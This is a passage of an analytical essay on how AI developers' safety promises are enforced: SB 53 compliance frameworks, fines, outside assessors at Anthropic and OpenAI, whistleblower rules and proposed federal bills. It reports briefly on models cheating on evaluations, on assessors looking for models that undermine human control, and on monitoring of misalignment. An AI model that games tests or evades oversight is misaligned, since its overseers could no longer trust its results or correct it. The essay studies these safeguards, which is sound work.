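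OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of California's SB 53 and the European code, and names it as its framework under the California law. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework covers more in some ways. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, counting any single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. It also includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections.

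But the requirement to halt development of a Critical model appears only in the voluntary policy, so OpenAI could probably drop it in the coming rewrite without having to publish a justification under SB 53. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would also be harder to bring today. It relied on a rule in the Preparedness Framework about internal use, and the legal document covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model will evade human oversight.

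Before California's SB 53 came into force, Anthropic separated its legal compliance document from its voluntary policy. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its "voluntary safety policy". In the same statement it praised the law for ensuring that commitments like its own "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It did so openly, which is consistent with the statement. But the promise was in the voluntary policy, and withdrawing it did not by itself expose the company to a fine.

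A developer can have innocent reasons to keep its safety policy separate from its legal compliance document. Anthropic explains that its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while laws define the term with specific thresholds. Putting every legal obligation into one policy would also make it long and its most important safeguards hard to find. At OpenAI, though, the legal department oversees changes to the compliance document, and lawyers have good reason to prefer wording that the company cannot easily breach.

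Breaking a voluntary policy can have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. It can seldom fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose an order and fine the company for violating it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaching a 2012 settlement. This was about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue, three times the maximum share that the EU can fine an AI developer. Facebook's share price rose on the day newspapers reported the deal, probably because investors had feared something worse.

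### Whether liability discourages strong promises

It is easier to catch a developer breaking its word if it wrote "we will stop training within a day" than if it wrote "we will take appropriate measures". If breaking a published promise can lead to a fine, a cautious lawyer will recommend the vaguer wording. OpenAI's legal document contains a good deal of it. For example, the company "may" consult outside experts and applies "appropriate" measures to keep risk at "acceptable levels".

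California's fine is too small to explain much of this caution. A one-in-five chance of paying $1 million costs $200,000 on average, which a company might accept in return for a promise that impressed customers. A European fine could be a thousand times larger, and if a court found that a company had broken its own rules, that finding could help other people sue it. Legislators who set a larger fine make developers more likely to keep their promises but also give them a reason to promise less.

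The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI left the halt rule in its voluntary policy when it published the legal document, and followed at least part of the rule in August. Liability does not seem to have stopped the company from making strong promises, though it may have kept them out of the enforceable text. Anthropic did not mention legal risk among its reasons for the February rewrite.

Legislators can avoid the trade-off by deciding what a framework must contain. If every developer has to state when it would delay a release, none can escape the fine by leaving that out. Anthropic proposed a minimum set of standards for a federal law in its December statement, although it wanted them to be "flexible, lightweight requirements".

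### What outside assessors can find out

In Heron's case, raising the chance of exposure from one in five to more than three in five would stop the launch even with no fine. Developers have recently let outsiders see much more, though the terms vary widely.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, October 2026). They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

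Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That counts in the company's favour, but a veto weakens the evidence from every published review, since readers cannot tell how many critical ones a developer has blocked. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little chance of noticing anything the staff who wrote it might have left out.

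METR had more access when it examined the risks from automated AI research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive private data as well as the unpublished report. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Developers usually make such judgments alone, but in this case an outside reviewer with access to private data publicly questioned one.

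OpenAI had kept similar control in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's summary. METR was still able to publish that the model had tried to cheat on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators deeper access in September, after the Hugging Face break-in. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six members, who use company laptops and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later.

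| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, and staff are encouraged to talk to it | Its own findings, with no veto. Anthropic can redact a few categories fixed in advance, and METR can say whether it thinks the redactions are justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because it is unflattering |
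| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, and records of earlier runs | Findings on released models only. OpenAI can request redactions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Under a restriction quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. So if an engineer told Apollo that managers had rushed a safety test, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified statement.

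Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the hardest for anyone else to check. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it is taking no payment. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz likens this work to contracting.

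These terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise on 12 September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but not Altman's promise. Since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, it is too soon to say that OpenAI has broken the promise. So far OpenAI has received some critical press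 over the shortfall but has had no other visible loss.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing one early helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a rule, which gives attackers nothing to exploit.

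In September, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a plain no. METR had admitted that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argued that a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw. The stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The October terms removed the veto, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement when it expects bad news, though ending it would also make news and do the company some harm.

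OpenAI's assessors are mostly examining how its models behave and whether its monitors work, so they are more likely to discover that a safeguard is weak than that a manager knew this and launched anyway because a rival was ahead. Amodei's September pledge was broader, since he wanted embedded evaluators to check whether companies were keeping their safety commitments.

### What employees can report

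Employees are better placed than any assessor to notice a decision of that kind. Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously to a choice of at least two recipients, one of whom must be a board member if the complaint is about the officer in charge of the policy. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also gives at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading.

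Anthropic normally keeps these reports internal. It "may" announce a confirmed breach that affects safety, but has not promised to. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

According to Steptoe, California's law lets a whistleblower who suffers retaliation ask a court to stop it and recover legal fees, and once the employee has made an initial case, the developer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to manage the gravest risks, and they must be reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who reveals only that managers ignored the developer's voluntary policy might not qualify.

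A developer can also report its own failures. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing model misbehavior, along with six cases from the previous six months. Outsiders would probably never have found these incidents themselves. But OpenAI decides what to disclose, and reporting that a model misbehaved is less embarrassing than reporting that an executive overruled the safety team.

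### Staff, customers, investors and lawmakers

The unofficial penalties for breaking a promise could be far larger than the fines. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He was reinstated within days, which showed how much power the staff had. But they were defending their chief executive, and many owned shares whose value depended on the outcome. No developer is known to have faced a staff revolt on this scale over a safety policy.

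In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research never received it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Other safety researchers also left. Yet investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion that October, up from about $86 billion earlier in the year. Losing Leike may have slowed the company's safety research, but it did no visible commercial damage.

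Departures penalize a developer for breaking a promise, but they can also reduce internal opposition to breaking the next one. The employees who care most about a promise are the most likely to resign over it.

There is little sign that customers punish broken promises. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the AI race in September 2026, seven months after it withdrew its promise to pause. Its customers may have disapproved but stayed because its models were good, in which case their disapproval did not reduce its revenue. Customers can even punish a developer for keeping a limit. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's government business because the company would not lift its restrictions on certain military uses. Those restrictions governed how customers may use the models and were separate from the promise to pause.

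*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which will soon give investors more power over the company. American investors can sue a company that misled them in its filings, so a false statement about safety practices could cost Anthropic much more than any penalty in SB 53. But investors sue to recover their own losses, and they would have none if a broken promise raised profits and harmed only other people. The threat of lawsuits gives the company another reason to describe its policies as intentions that it may change.

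Developers worry about stricter laws, but one company's misconduct can bring rules that bind the whole industry. Suppose a scandal led to regulation that cost each of four similar developers $400 million. The developer that caused it would pay only a quarter of the total, and the leading company might lose less than its rivals if the rules made it harder for them to catch up. Developers also help shape the legal response. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that was tougher than a pending proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and that would have overridden much state law.

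### Whether a small fine could become a fee

At day-care centres in Haifa, more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. Managers at a developer who had felt morally bound by their policy might likewise conclude that a breach is a minor matter if the maximum fine equals 18 minutes of revenue.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its published framework in California breaks the law, whereas the Haifa parents could think they were buying extra time. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors may not choose to break the law because it is profitable. SB 53's $1 million fine can therefore turn a voluntary promise into one that directors may not break for profit, provided the promise is in the published framework.

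Small fines may make breaches more likely by showing developers how light the penalty is. If California settles its first case for $500,000 and the story soon fades, developers will lower their estimates of the penalty. A regulator could limit this effect by publishing a detailed account of what the company did, because the damage to its reputation would hurt the company more than the fine.

If this effect occurred, developers would breach their legal frameworks more often after the first small fine, but would keep the promises in their voluntary policies about as often as before. There has been too little enforcement so far to check this.

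### Bills that would let the government block a model

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

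The proposals differ in what they add to that power. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have more freedom to decide what counts as too dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

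This kind of liability still works as a price. It makes a developer take harm to strangers into account, but only up to what the company is worth, and the developer may go ahead anyway if the expected gain is larger.

A power to block works differently. If Heron's developer needs approval and the regulator refuses, the developer cannot simply pay to release the model and collect the $300 million. It could in theory release the model without approval, but everyone would know within hours, and a government that can stop the sale can take away most of the gain. Anthropic had no realistic way to keep selling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the government ordered it to suspend them in June. The developer's attitude to its own promises then matters less, because a calculating firm and a citizen firm would both wait for approval.

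The regulator's judgment matters more. Officials may approve a model that the developer's own policy would have held back, for instance to stay ahead of China. The developer could then cite the approval as a reason to relax its policy. Officials may also lack the staff to understand what they are approving.

A ban on training or internal use would be only as effective as the detection of violations. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would make detection more likely if they could see all of a developer's computers. Unlike METR's team at Anthropic, they would not need the company's permission to stay.
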